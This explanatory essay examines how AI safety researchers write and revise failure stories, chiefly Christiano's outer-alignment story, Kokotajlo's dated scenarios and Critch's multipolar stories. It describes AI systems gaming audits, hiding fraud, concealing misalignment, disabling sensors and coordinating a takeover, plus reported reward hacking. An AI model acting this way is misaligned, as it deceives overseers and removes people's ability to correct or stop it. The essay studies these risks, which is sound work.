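# How researchers use stories about AI failure to revise their views of AI risk

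## What is a failure story, and how does it differ from a forecast or from fiction?

A failure story is a concrete narrative in which the development of artificial intelligence (AI) ends badly. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, write such stories to work out step by step how a disaster could happen. They post most of them on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, admit that parts are guesswork, and then argue about them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the now standard method of training AI systems on human judgements, published an influential early example in 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, has since 2021 published stories that place events in particular years.

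Many failure stories make abstract risks tangible for readers, and *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Dakara and Pfau, describes the genre mainly by this effect. But the effect on readers doesn't explain why a researcher who already believes in the risk would write one. Christiano and Kokotajlo write them largely to check their own views. That purpose explains much of what looks odd to outsiders, such as a premise that the author disowns or a preface full of apologies.

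### The basic terms

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, which is a score for how well the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system over very many trials to raise that score. Nobody can yet inspect the finished system and give a complete account of what it has learned to pursue. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what you want. Researchers often divide the problem of building an aligned AI into two parts.

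Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines a company that trains a chatbot to maximise user engagement, defines engagement as average conversation length, and gets a chatbot that stalls. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) describes inner alignment failure as a case where developers know what to tell the AI to do but cannot make it safely do that. An example is a system with some unrelated aim that performs well in training only so that people will later give it power.

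Real cases can be hard to classify as outer or inner failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says that AI systems are getting better at making their work seem good faster than they are getting better at doing good work. This may be because the people and programs that score the work reward what looks good, which would be an outer failure, or because the systems have picked up a goal of their own, which would be an inner failure. Researchers do not agree on exact definitions of the two terms, and a user who sees only the bad work usually cannot tell which one applies.

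Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called "fast" or "slow" depending on its length. In the notes to *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano considers the move from a "kind-of-weird world" to runaway progress taking three months (a fast takeoff), three years, or thirty years (a slow one). Some writers also use the word for the event that starts this process. In a July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo used it to mean the point at which AI has fully automated AI research and development.

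AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. It can begin without an attack. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* starts from a world that has become hard for humans to understand because AI systems that are numerous, fast and more expert than any person run so much of it. If those systems then turned on the people who nominally supervise them, and the supervisors could neither follow events nor intervene, that would be a takeover.

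A threat model describes what could cause a harm and by what steps. In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. He says both must use the same notion of powerful AI. Otherwise, a researcher could show that one kind of system would be dangerous while predicting that companies will build a different kind.

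A group of DeepMind safety researchers gave a worked example of a threat model in *Clarifying AI X-risk*. Their development model is that companies scale up today's kind of large neural network, adjust it with human feedback, and need few further breakthroughs. Their risk model covers two faults, which correspond roughly to outer and inner failures. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, which the group weights slightly more, a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from what people wanted in new circumstances. The group asked which route would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. They treated the probability of such a catastrophe as a separate question, so a reader could accept the threat model completely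 and still put that probability at one percent or at fifty.

A failure story includes at least some dates, places or people who act. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the claim that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and describes how that could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe.

### Why researchers turned to stories

In the AXRP interview, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, and that the worst possible failure would lose nearly all of its value. These figures don't come with a sequence of events, so a listener can accept or reject them but cannot question a particular step, for example by objecting that somebody would surely notice. Shah made a related complaint in his slides, that the field as a whole did not yet have compelling examples of development models or risk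 models.

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, lists the first purpose of its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) as checking that abstract views about that future have plausible concrete instances. The group wanted to check hopeful scenarios as well as extinction. For example, someone can believe that AI companies will soon be richer than most states and that governments will regulate them firmly, without noticing the tension between these beliefs. To write a story about specific events, that person has to decide whether the regulator or the company prevails when they conflict.

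Writers can learn something even when they fail to write a consistent story. In the preface to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves itself at runaway speed. The only internally consistent trajectory Shlegeris could write was "a ridiculously fast takeoff". Kokotajlo then tried, and reported that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future"; at numerous points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. A writer who gets stuck may have an incoherent view, or may just not know enough economics. Either way, the writer finds a gap that a general discussion of "slow takeoff" would probably not have revealed.

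The other reason is a shortage of cases. Aviation investigators can study wreckage and flight recorders, but there is no record of an AI takeover. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, "except that it's an even larger departure from past case studies". They still thought the attempt worthwhile, as it is for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. The analogy supports doing the exercise more than it supports trusting any particular result, because war-gamers start with a real map, known weapons and the history of earlier campaigns.

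Kokotajlo also thinks the record may stay thin until it is too late to use. He told Rodriguez that a capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so developers lack a fast, reliable way to see all their errors. This argument applies only to concealed failures. People can already study ordinary ones, such as the shoddy work in the Redwood complaint, and a story about the future can start from them.

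### Four kinds of narrative that look alike

A conditional story is a failure story whose author chooses some assumptions, including ones the author thinks unlikely, and works out what follows. The standard example is Christiano's 2021 story, which assumes that alignment is somewhat harder, and society more competent, than he expects. Critics can't refute the story by arguing that society will be less competent, because Christiano agrees. They have to show that the ending doesn't follow from the assumptions, or that the assumptions are too far-fetched for the consequences to matter.

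A dated scenario is a story that places events in particular months or years, so that readers can check it later. In *What 2026 looks like*, for instance, AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. A dated scenario may also be its author's best guess. By "best guess", Kokotajlo meant in 2021 that he knew of no similarly detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible, not that the story would probably come true. Every added claim lowers the chance that all of them hold. He thinks it extremely unlikely that events will follow *AI 2027* to the letter.

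Readers misread the year in the title of *AI 2027* often enough that the team added a note in November 2025. The year was their mode at the time of publication, the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a person can. Their medians, the dates with equal probability on either side, were somewhat later. A forecaster's mode and median differ when the possible dates trail off far into the future, as they do for a technology that might arrive soon or take decades.

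*AI 2027* also has a branch, a point where a story splits into versions because one assumption or decision differs. AI Futures Project's announcement, *Our first project*, lists one version that ends in AI takeover and another that ends in "utopia (sort of)". The same organisation's later *AI 2040* (2026) describes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *AI 2040* recommends the deal and does not predict that it will happen, but it does predict what would follow if it did. A critic who says that the two governments would never sign is therefore disputing the recommendation, while one who says that the treaty would collapse within a year is disputing the forecast.

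A parable's author starts with a lesson and chooses events to illustrate it. The post *AI Fables* calls for more of these, and describes fables as short stories with a particular aesthetic sensibility that convey a lesson. For example, a fable might describe a village that hires a clever stranger to guard its grain and later finds that it cannot dismiss him. The story doesn't predict an event, so it needs no date. Its events aren't evidence for the lesson, since the author could have chosen others, so critics should ask whether the lesson is true of AI.

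Entertainment has to hold an audience, but it may still be useful to researchers. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), a catalogue of stories from AI Impacts, includes mainstream entertainment alongside AI Impacts' own vignettes, provided the compilers find enough in it that is plausible or "correctly evocative". The catalogue labels each story by type, which is sensible because readers often cannot tell the types apart by the prose alone.

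### Forecast or fiction

In *forecasts vs. fiction*, on jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun raised the complaint that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi". Kokotajlo replied that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, while he had been trying to guess what would actually happen. He called most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

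In his 2021 preface, Kokotajlo turns this into a rule about the order of writing. Most authors choose an ending first and arrange the story to reach it. Kokotajlo instead wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. The *AI 2027* team also wrote period by period, without aiming at a particular ending. The rule is a good one, but his team has not always followed it. After finishing the first ending of *AI 2027*, they wrote a second to show a more hopeful way things could go. They started from roughly the same premises, but they knew in advance what sort of ending they needed.

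A story's style doesn't show whether it is a forecast or fiction either. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess. A newspaper column, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called the result "essentially, a piece of rigorously researched science fiction". That fairly describes how it reads, but it leaves out the team's accountability for its predictions. A novelist would not have to explain why 2027 turned out differently, whereas Kokotajlo told Sun that he expects plenty of criticism for whatever the team got wrong.

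Participants were already taking both approaches at an early online workshop where they set a timer and wrote stories about the future of AI. Some, including Kokotajlo, wrote timelines that began in the present and gave dates for events. Many others treated it as a fiction exercise and described a day in somebody's life. Kokotajlo's made-up example is a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. Such a story doesn't explain how the world gets from today to 2035, so critics have no intermediate steps to dispute.

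That makes the day-in-the-life tale a poor forecast. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks openly fictional pieces are still worth writing. In the introduction to *Stories*, a collection he began in mid-2023, he writes that fiction "forces concreteness", both about the future and about how people or AIs experience it. He sorts his pieces into traditional short stories, mostly about the human side of the future; vignettes and fables that explore an idea more directly; and what he calls AI autofiction, which describes the world from the perspective of a future AI.

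Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* opens with a man who wears augmented reality glasses for several months with the built-in AI assistant switched off, because he is uneasy at the thought of an AI watching and judging him. A timeline would record how many people own the glasses but probably not why he leaves the assistant off, though reasons like his affect how quickly people adopt a technology.

Ngo and Kokotajlo both value concrete detail, but they get different things from it. Kokotajlo's method requires a writer to say what causes what, and when, while Ngo's requires a writer to say what the events would be like to live through, and why a particular person would go along with them or refuse. Ngo's fiction can show researchers a possibility they had not thought of, but they need other evidence to judge how likely it is. A scenario with dates can at least be checked against what later happens.

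### The main works by date

- March 2019: Christiano, *What failure looks like*
- April 2021: Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*
- June 2021: Kokotajlo, *Vignettes workshop* (announcement)
- August 2021: Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like*
- October 2021: AI Impacts, *AI Vignettes Project*
- February 2023: Christiano, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (talk)
- From mid-2023: Ngo, *Stories* (collection)
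- April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*
- 2026: AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*

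## How is a failure story put together?

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* opens with a short note on how the story differs from what Christiano expects, then tells the story, and ends with a list of ways to vary it. A narrator who says "we" speaks for investors, generals and the public, and describes a few years in which AI transforms the economy. The story has no hero, dates or invented company.

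### The opening note

Besides the harder alignment problem and the more competent society, Christiano notes that the story differs from what he expects in two more ways. The outcome is worse, and inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. He guesses that the story is at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes.

If he ranked a hundred possible futures by how hard alignment turns out to be, only ten to twenty would have alignment as hard as in the story, or harder. If he ranked them by how well society copes, only ten to twenty would have a society as competent as the one in the story, or more so. (Strictly, that is the 80th to 90th percentile of competence, but he evidently counts from the unusual end.) He therefore considers each setting unlikely but not absurd.

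Christiano can't simply choose the outcome, as he can the other items in the note. He chooses how hard alignment is, how competent society is and how much trouble inner alignment causes, and the ending has to follow from those choices. A competent society and easy inner alignment help humanity, and hard alignment hurts it. He keeps inner alignment easy partly because he particularly cares about outer alignment. He also thinks the failures in this story contribute to treachery, where a system behaves well until it can seize power, and he wanted a simpler story.

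He calls the story "pretty informal" and the latest in "a long journey of gradually-improving stories". He had written it some months earlier, and posted it after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published a similar one. He planned to keep examining the parts that made no sense, and thought it very plausible that doing so would change his views about alignment. One reader later praised him for marking the elements he found unlikely, saying this helps keep people from mistaking detail for plausibility.

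### AI runs the economy and people lose track

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other systems design the factories and the robots inside them, and financial AI decides what to fund based on AI-produced forecasts and audits. Defence contractors design drones with AI, and AI helps the Pentagon decide which to buy. AI also designs new AI. Investors fear missing out, and nobody knows whether this is a bubble, but people can see huge solar farms going up. American officials have no idea what a war would now look like, but they worry more about falling behind China, so their first priority is keeping the boom going.

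The plot requires AI to work so well over long periods that nobody can compete without it. Christiano states this assumption and adds that such AI is also risky, because a system that can plan far ahead can learn to take steps whose benefits come only later. If AI were good only at short, separate tasks, people could keep making the decisions that connect them, and the rest of the plot would not happen.

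People understand the boom at first, but then the factories become too complicated to understand. Engineers can't say why one robot design is better than another, or how much less robust a cheaper one is. Investment advice comes to depend on strange predictions, for example about the price of electricity, that no human analyst can assess. So people judge AI by its results. Amazon pays its shareholders, customers like the products, American cities survive the war games, and people's account balances rise.

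Developers can train AI to design factories by rewarding designs that people judge to be good, as long as people understand the designs. Once they don't, developers have to build the factory, measure what comes out, and reward the AI based on that. In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared this to selecting an organism by how well it does, without looking at how it makes decisions. AI systems then learn whatever leads to good measurements, and nobody checks how they get them.

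The step depends on AI knowledge becoming alien to people faster than they can learn it, and researchers disagree about whether it will. In *AMA*, an online "ask me anything" session from late April 2021, Christiano listed among the field's main disagreements whether people will basically understand what AI systems are doing, given some effort, or whether it will quickly become completely beyond them. He has since become more definite about AI research itself. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he predicted that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to review AI. This is still a forecast, and it covers only one field, while the story depends on the same thing happening in manufacturing, finance and war.

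Christiano granted in the talk that not understanding something isn't a disaster in itself. He doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works, and that does him no harm. But someone at Amazon does know, whereas in the story nobody does.

### Fraud, repairs and what the repairs teach

The first failures from judging AI by its results are small. The narrator's AI financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme, and people lose a lot of money before regulators shut it down. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports a great fourth quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine.

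People respond sensibly. When a fraud comes to light, they heavily penalize the responsible system in training. When an audit is corrected, they train on the corrected figures. They check on the city by satellite as well as by radio, they audit the auditors, and if somebody tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others are still watching.

For this to happen, society has to be competent enough to notice the frauds and keep paying for repairs. Alignment also has to be so hard that nobody finds a training method that makes AI systems want what people want, and adding more checks is the best anyone can do. Christiano admits that he leaves alignment research out of the narrative, although a huge amount of it would be going on, some of it by powerful AI assistants. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that the problem isn't very tractable. A critic who expects that research to succeed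 will disagree with the story here.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the repairs might backfire. Suppose an AI system has 100 chances to commit fraud, and auditors would eventually expose 90 of the frauds. The system earns 1 point for each fraud that stays hidden and loses 20 for each one exposed.

- A system that commits all hundred scores 10 − 1,800 = −1,790.
- An honest system scores 0.
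- A system that can tell which ten the auditors will miss, and commits only those, scores 10.

Training therefore favours the system that predicts the auditors over the honest one. If better audits expose ninety-nine frauds, the predictor's lead shrinks to 1 point but doesn't disappear. As the world gets more complicated, the share of frauds that auditors would miss may well grow again.

The AI systems in Christiano's story come to treat an early good report as only a signal, and take the real goal to include making sure that nothing looks suspicious next year. This is how a small inner alignment problem enters the story. He calls the failure an *outer* alignment failure because the systems still pursue what training rewarded, which is making things look good to people who have many instruments for checking. None of the systems has a secret aim of its own.

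The weak point is that an honest system would also pass the audits. In the talk, Christiano described a spectrum of ways an AI system might get a reward it doesn't deserve, such as flattering the user, writing code that fools a simple test, faking the logs, or compromising a server so that nobody can work out what happened. People will catch and punish many of these, so a system that wants reward will come to see them as mistakes. It may then learn to avoid all bad behavior, or only the kind that people would detect. Christiano said it was unclear to him which lesson training would produce. In the invented example, cheating earns more reward than honesty only because the system can predict which frauds will stay hidden.

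There is now some evidence that training can produce the cheating in the story. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that when developers penalise cheating, AI systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The story assumes more than this, because in it essentially all the systems that matter have learned to cheat this way.

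### People hand over the checking

Drones next become able to do harm that nobody can trace to an owner. Without automated defences, a city would be open to theft, kidnapping and extortion. Before it gets that bad, governments bring in regulations, a great many cameras and complicated book-keeping, which make somebody answerable for every attack. Christiano writes that, in effect, the harm a drone does now counts against the reward of every AI in the world. People can tell that the system works because they are safe, but they don't understand how it works, because AI systems built it and maintain it. Treaties between states become just as opaque, and academics study them much as biologists today study an organism they have little hope of understanding.

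At one point in this period, people can still stop. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can show it a good forecast of that. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and great products, and it isn't clear what the harm is.

This step depends on rival states failing to agree to stop together. That may be the easiest assumption in the story for people to change by choice. An AI system that can forecast what a state would lose by stopping alone might also help two governments negotiate a joint stop. Christiano doesn't consider such an agreement infeasible, and thinks it may be the easiest way to avoid this ending.

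### Warnings nobody can sort

At first, watchdog systems can explain to people why an event is part of a developing disaster, and people act on the explanations. Later the explanations become too complicated for anyone to tell real warnings from false ones. There have been false alarms all along, because developers can always train a watchdog to find something frightening, and the public eventually stops reacting.

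Inspections don't help. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way a human would understand. When people take a factory apart, they find masses of incomprehensible robots and components. They can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

For this to happen, every AI system must be unable to explain a real danger in a way a person could check. If even one kind of system could do so, developers could reward its true warnings and penalise its false ones, and the watchdogs would get better. This is a strong assumption because people can often check arguments they could never have come up with, and the story requires them to be unable to do so for the dangers that matter most.

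### The sensors fail

By this point in the story, AI systems have become very good at preventing any disaster that would show up on camera, because the forecasts would show it coming, so the only disasters left are those that no instrument records. AI systems plant security flaws in sensors, disrupt communications and physically destroy equipment too fast for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who would try to intervene. From the machines' perspective everything is perfect, while people are dead or powerless.

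Better sensors would not have saved the people in the story. AI can design new sensors, but only to improve existing measures. To extend what they measure, people have to anticipate a new way for things to go wrong, and they do this far too slowly for the automated world around them. Experts who think about the problem are therefore not very surprised by how things end, and can't name a single event they should have prevented.

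The ending also requires a great many AI systems to fail at about the same time. If one system attacked the cameras on its own, others would have reason to report it, since they are rewarded for finding fraud. The story barely explains why they don't. Christiano explained it in the talk by comparing the situation to a human revolt or coup. Each system obeys while it expects the others to obey, because rebelling alone would fail, but it has reason to join in once it expects the others to rebel. A war or a run of strange breakdowns could set off such a revolt.

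This only partly fits the story. If a revolt spread because the world was visibly going badly wrong, people would see it too, but in the story the failure appears in no report. Christiano also called the talk's conclusions somewhat speculative, and put their probability in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely.

### Multiplying the percentiles

Turning the opening note into a probability requires an assumption about how alignment difficulty, social competence and the outcome are related. If they were independent, so that knowing one gave no information about the others, the chance that all three turn out at least as extreme as in the story would be p × p × p, where p is the chance for each one and lies between 0.1 and 0.2. That gives 0.1% to 0.8%. If inner alignment counts as a fourth independent axis, the range falls to 0.01% to 0.16%.

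But they are not independent, because the outcome depends on the other two. The correct formula is

P(hard, competent, bad) = P(hard) × P(competent | hard) × P(bad | hard and competent)

where the vertical bar means "given". Take 0.15 for each of the first two factors, which multiply to 0.0225. The last factor is the chance of an ending this bad in a world where alignment is hard and society is competent. Hard alignment pushes it up and competence pushes it down, so it could be well above 0.15 or well below. If half of such worlds ended this badly, the total would be about 1.1%. If one in twenty did, it would be about 0.1%.

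The middle factor could also change, since early, stubborn failures may make a society more careful. The percentiles alone are consistent with any answer from zero up to 10–20%, which would be the result if the same futures were extreme on every axis.

These figures cover only futures in which society does unusually well, so none of them is the probability of AI takeover. AI systems might also take over where society copes as badly as Christiano expects, or worse, and those futures make up most of the range. His estimates of the total risk were far larger. In the AXRP interview he guessed a loss of 10 or 20 percent of the future's value, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. A failure can't destroy more than all of that value, so an expected loss of 10 percent implies at least a 10 percent chance of some alignment failure, though not necessarily a takeover. In April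 2023 he put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, a figure that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. That is at least 27 times the product of the three percentiles.

### Why make society competent?

The people who matter in Christiano's story mostly do their jobs, though there is some corruption in the background. This makes the story less plausible, but it also means that nobody can blame the failure on incompetence. If AI systems took over after a company skipped its audits, readers would conclude that companies should do their audits. In Christiano's story, companies do their audits, regulators act and states sign treaties, and people lose control anyway. If each step in the story is sound, more of the same would not have been enough. People would have needed something missing from the story, such as a training method that produces aligned systems,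 a lot more time, or an agreement to stop.

The assumption that inner alignment is easy works the same way. Someone who finds it far-fetched that a machine would secretly plot against its makers can't dismiss the story on those grounds, because the AI systems in it only pursue what training rewarded.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a Cold Takes post, the researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the opposite choice. She imagines a company called Magma that races forward and makes only a naive safety effort. She chose these assumptions to work out what would happen if people took only basic and obvious precautions, and so what further measures have to achieve, not because she believes them. She leaves the question of whether real companies would be more careful to later posts by a colleague, so it isn't an objection to her story.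 Her story can't show whether being more careful would be enough, which is the question Christiano's story addresses.

Granting a favourable assumption strengthens an argument only if things would go at least as badly without it. This isn't obvious for the assumption that society is competent. A less competent society would suffer more visible frauds and accidents, which might frighten it into stopping in time. In Christiano's story, the repairs prevent these small disasters. He thinks a less competent world could well collapse earlier and more messily, but that is a different story and needs its own argument.

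In the *AMA* session, someone asked Christiano to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and explain why. His best guess was "kind of like this story", but with much less competence. In his version, people don't even use the best available methods. AI systems generalise badly over long periods, so their long-range predictions don't reflect the real risk of collapse. The systems never need to seize the sensors, because things go wrong gradually while everyone yells about it. Part of this pessimism came from the COVID-19 pandemic. He had thought there was a moderate chance that people would rise to a challenge that was doing them so much harm and had so much of their attention, but he judged their response to be about as good as usual.

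Christiano's story differs most from his best guess in its watchdogs. In his best guess, they give pretty good arguments that something is wrong, but institutions can't respond intelligently. In the story, people have already fixed every problem a watchdog can explain to them, so only the incomprehensible ones are left. The strangest parts of the plot, the useless warnings and the silent failure of the sensors, are there because Christiano made society so competent.

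## What happens when the assumptions are changed?

Christiano's best guess in the *AMA* session and the story he published that same month differ mainly in how well people cope, and both end in disaster. The best guess had to end that way because the person who asked the question had told him to assume extinction, so the shared ending doesn't show that competence makes no difference. Changing an assumption tests a story only if the writer leaves the ending open and works forward from the change.

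If the bad ending survives, the assumption wasn't doing the work, and critics can stop arguing about it. If the ending goes away, they have found something worth arguing about. How much it's worth depends on two quantities. Let p be the probability that an assumption holds, a the probability of disaster if it does, and b the probability of disaster if it doesn't. Then

P(disaster) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

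If two readers agree that the probability of disaster is a when an assumption holds and b when it doesn't, but give the assumption different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, their estimates of the overall risk will differ by (p₁ − p₂) × (a − b). In an invented example with only two possible takeoff lengths, disaster is 50% likely after a three-month takeoff and 10% likely after a thirty-year one. A reader who puts 60% on the short takeoff and a reader who puts 20% on it differ about the risk by 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. If disaster were instead 30% likely after the short takeoff and 28% likely after the long one, their disagreement about speed would change their estimates by only 0.8 points, too little to be worth settling.

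Changing one assumption at a time can hide causes that matter. Suppose people would lose control of AI if companies raced each other to build it, and would also lose control if states did. Removing either race alone leaves the ending unchanged, so a writer who does this will conclude that neither race matters, even though stopping both would have prevented the disaster. Nobody can run the altered world to see what would happen, so the author has to decide. Varying a story therefore shows what the author's argument depends on, but the author may still be wrong about what either race would lead to.

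### Christiano's own variations

At the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano changes several of his assumptions, starting with what AI systems learn from training. In the story, they keep trying to make things look good to well-equipped human judges. Instead, a system might come to care about its own training score, identify with whichever copy of itself is receiving the training data, and want that data to be good. It would only have to take over the machines it runs on, not fool every camera in the world. Or a system might have some arbitrary goal and perform well in training to get power it can use later. It could leave the cameras alone, as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled.

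Christiano thinks both versions lead to similar stories, usually with a somewhat earlier failure. Extra sensors would help much less against these systems, but he thinks people would have more technical ways out. He expects some researchers, for example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about alignment, to find the version he chose extremely implausible. Since both versions end in failure, the dispute about what systems learn matters more for how to respond to the danger than for whether it exists. For example, extra sensors are a poor investment for someone who expects the second kind of system.

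He also thinks the plot would still make sense if many details of how the AI works inside were different. The systems could do more or less explicit planning, or even involve almost no learning.

Christiano set his story in a three-year takeoff, which feels a bit fast to him. He guesses that takeoff will last between 3 and 30 years, depending largely on when one starts counting. He writes that a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. A slower takeoff would also give AI systems more rounds of audits to learn from, which is how they learn to hide fraud in his story, but he evidently thinks the extra time for people matters more.

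By his own account, a sceptic should argue with him about speed. He thinks speed depends partly on regulation and on whether rivalry between the United States and China forces quick adoption, so governments could also change it.

Christiano suspects that a less competent society would collapse earlier, but he doesn't say whether that makes the disaster more likely. Early accidents might frighten people into stopping, but they could also destroy infrastructure and public trust, leaving society less able to respond to the next accident.

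He also leaves open how AI assistants would affect alignment research, which depends on how well people can use AI for the work, how well organised the researchers are, and whether they recognise good ideas and act on them. He says he didn't choose a story in which alignment work done in advance is especially valuable, and thinks it may only be so if takeoff is much faster or people respond much worse at the time.

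### Critch: change who does what

Every version on Christiano's list contains AI systems that learned the wrong thing. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, from 2021, moves the cause to competition among many companies and states. "Multipolar" means having several AI-enabled powers instead of one.

In his main story, the Production Web, companies buy software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade mostly with each other. Because banks are too slow for them, they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors no paper trail to follow. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop. The companies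 gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with some details changed. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the strict countries relax theirs or fall behind. A fast version takes about two years and starts with a currency company that releases free bargaining software. People die out in every version. He also varies a story called Flash War, in which two countries each threaten annihilation in response to any attack. One false alarm kills everyone, whether machines launch the weapons automatically or people do it under orders to retaliate.

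The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and some wander off and come back, but the group still arrives. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company wouldn't be enough, and might be harder than changing the structure around it.

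His variations support part of this, since they show that it doesn't matter whether managers or engineers go first. But every version of the Production Web keeps the competitive pressure, and in every version the AI systems end up ignoring the companies' shareholders. Critics of the story have concentrated on the AI systems ignoring shareholders. Shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI that did what they wanted would warn them about the oxygen and spend some money on keeping them alive.

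The reply is that competition erodes loyalty. A board that meets regularly to check on its AI is slower than one that doesn't, so each board cuts its meetings, even though it wishes the others would stop cutting theirs. Whether this leads to extinction depends partly on how much loyalty costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ruthless companies reinvest 99% of their income, while a careful one reinvests 95% and spends the difference on people. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, then by the time the ruthless companies have grown by a factor of 10,000, the careful one has grown by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. It has fallen behind but is still in business. Competition alone would therefore displace people very slowly, unless looking after them costs far more than this or the AI has already stopped trying to do so.

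Flash War is a better example for Critch because it doesn't require any AI to be disloyal. Its weak point is that two countries must hand such a decision to a system that can't predict its own false alarms, or to people who will act on its output.

### Hanson: give the law the same machines

The economist Robin Hanson would change the assumption that institutions fall behind. His *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* answers two other posts by Christiano, not the 2021 story, but one of them has a similar plot, in which automated organisations trained to maximise profit become much more powerful than their owners and the police. Hanson assumes there is no "foom", a sudden jump in which one AI leaves everybody else behind. He argues that if one organisation then has advanced abilities, most others have them too, including government and the law, so evading a contract or a regulation should be about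 as hard as it is today. He thinks people can be fine if the law still respects their property or their political representation.

In the 2021 story, regulators do have AI as good as everyone else's, and it fails along with the rest. Christiano assumes that nobody knows how to train AI to represent anyone's wishes, so a regulator that buys AI trained the same way has the same problem as the company it regulates. The equal abilities in Hanson's argument protect people only if the government's AI works for the government. The disagreement is therefore mostly about alignment again, although Hanson presents it as one about institutions.

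Hanson's more serious objection to the story is that larger and more complex systems tend to have more coordination failures and spend more effort managing their own parts. Christiano expects future AI to avoid these problems, and Hanson suspects that this expectation comes from thinking of AI abstractly as "very smart" and so better at everything. If AI systems coordinate as badly as big organisations do, simultaneous attacks like the one on the sensors that ends the 2021 story should be rare, and people should see some failed attempts first.

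### Sorting the stories

In 2021, researchers compared seven AI takeover stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what the systems pursue. The stories include Christiano's and Critch's, the older idea of a single superintelligence that takes over a world much like today's, and one by Kokotajlo in which progress is gradual but one AI pulls ahead of the rest. A follow-up examined how strong competitive pressure must be in each story for people to keep using dangerous AI, and how far people can get by fixing misbehaviour case by case.

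| Story | Speed | Who takes over | What the AI pursues | Pressure the plot needs | How far quick fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Fast | One system | A badly chosen objective, or an unrelated goal | Little | No time to try |
| Critch's fast version of the Production Web | Fast | Many | Production and trade | Strong | Perhaps well, but no time |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Targets people can measure | Quite strong | Partly |
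| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Looking good to human judges | Somewhat strong | For a while |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Output | Very strong | For a while, with less effort |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Unrelated goals, such as avoiding shutdown | Strong | Barely |
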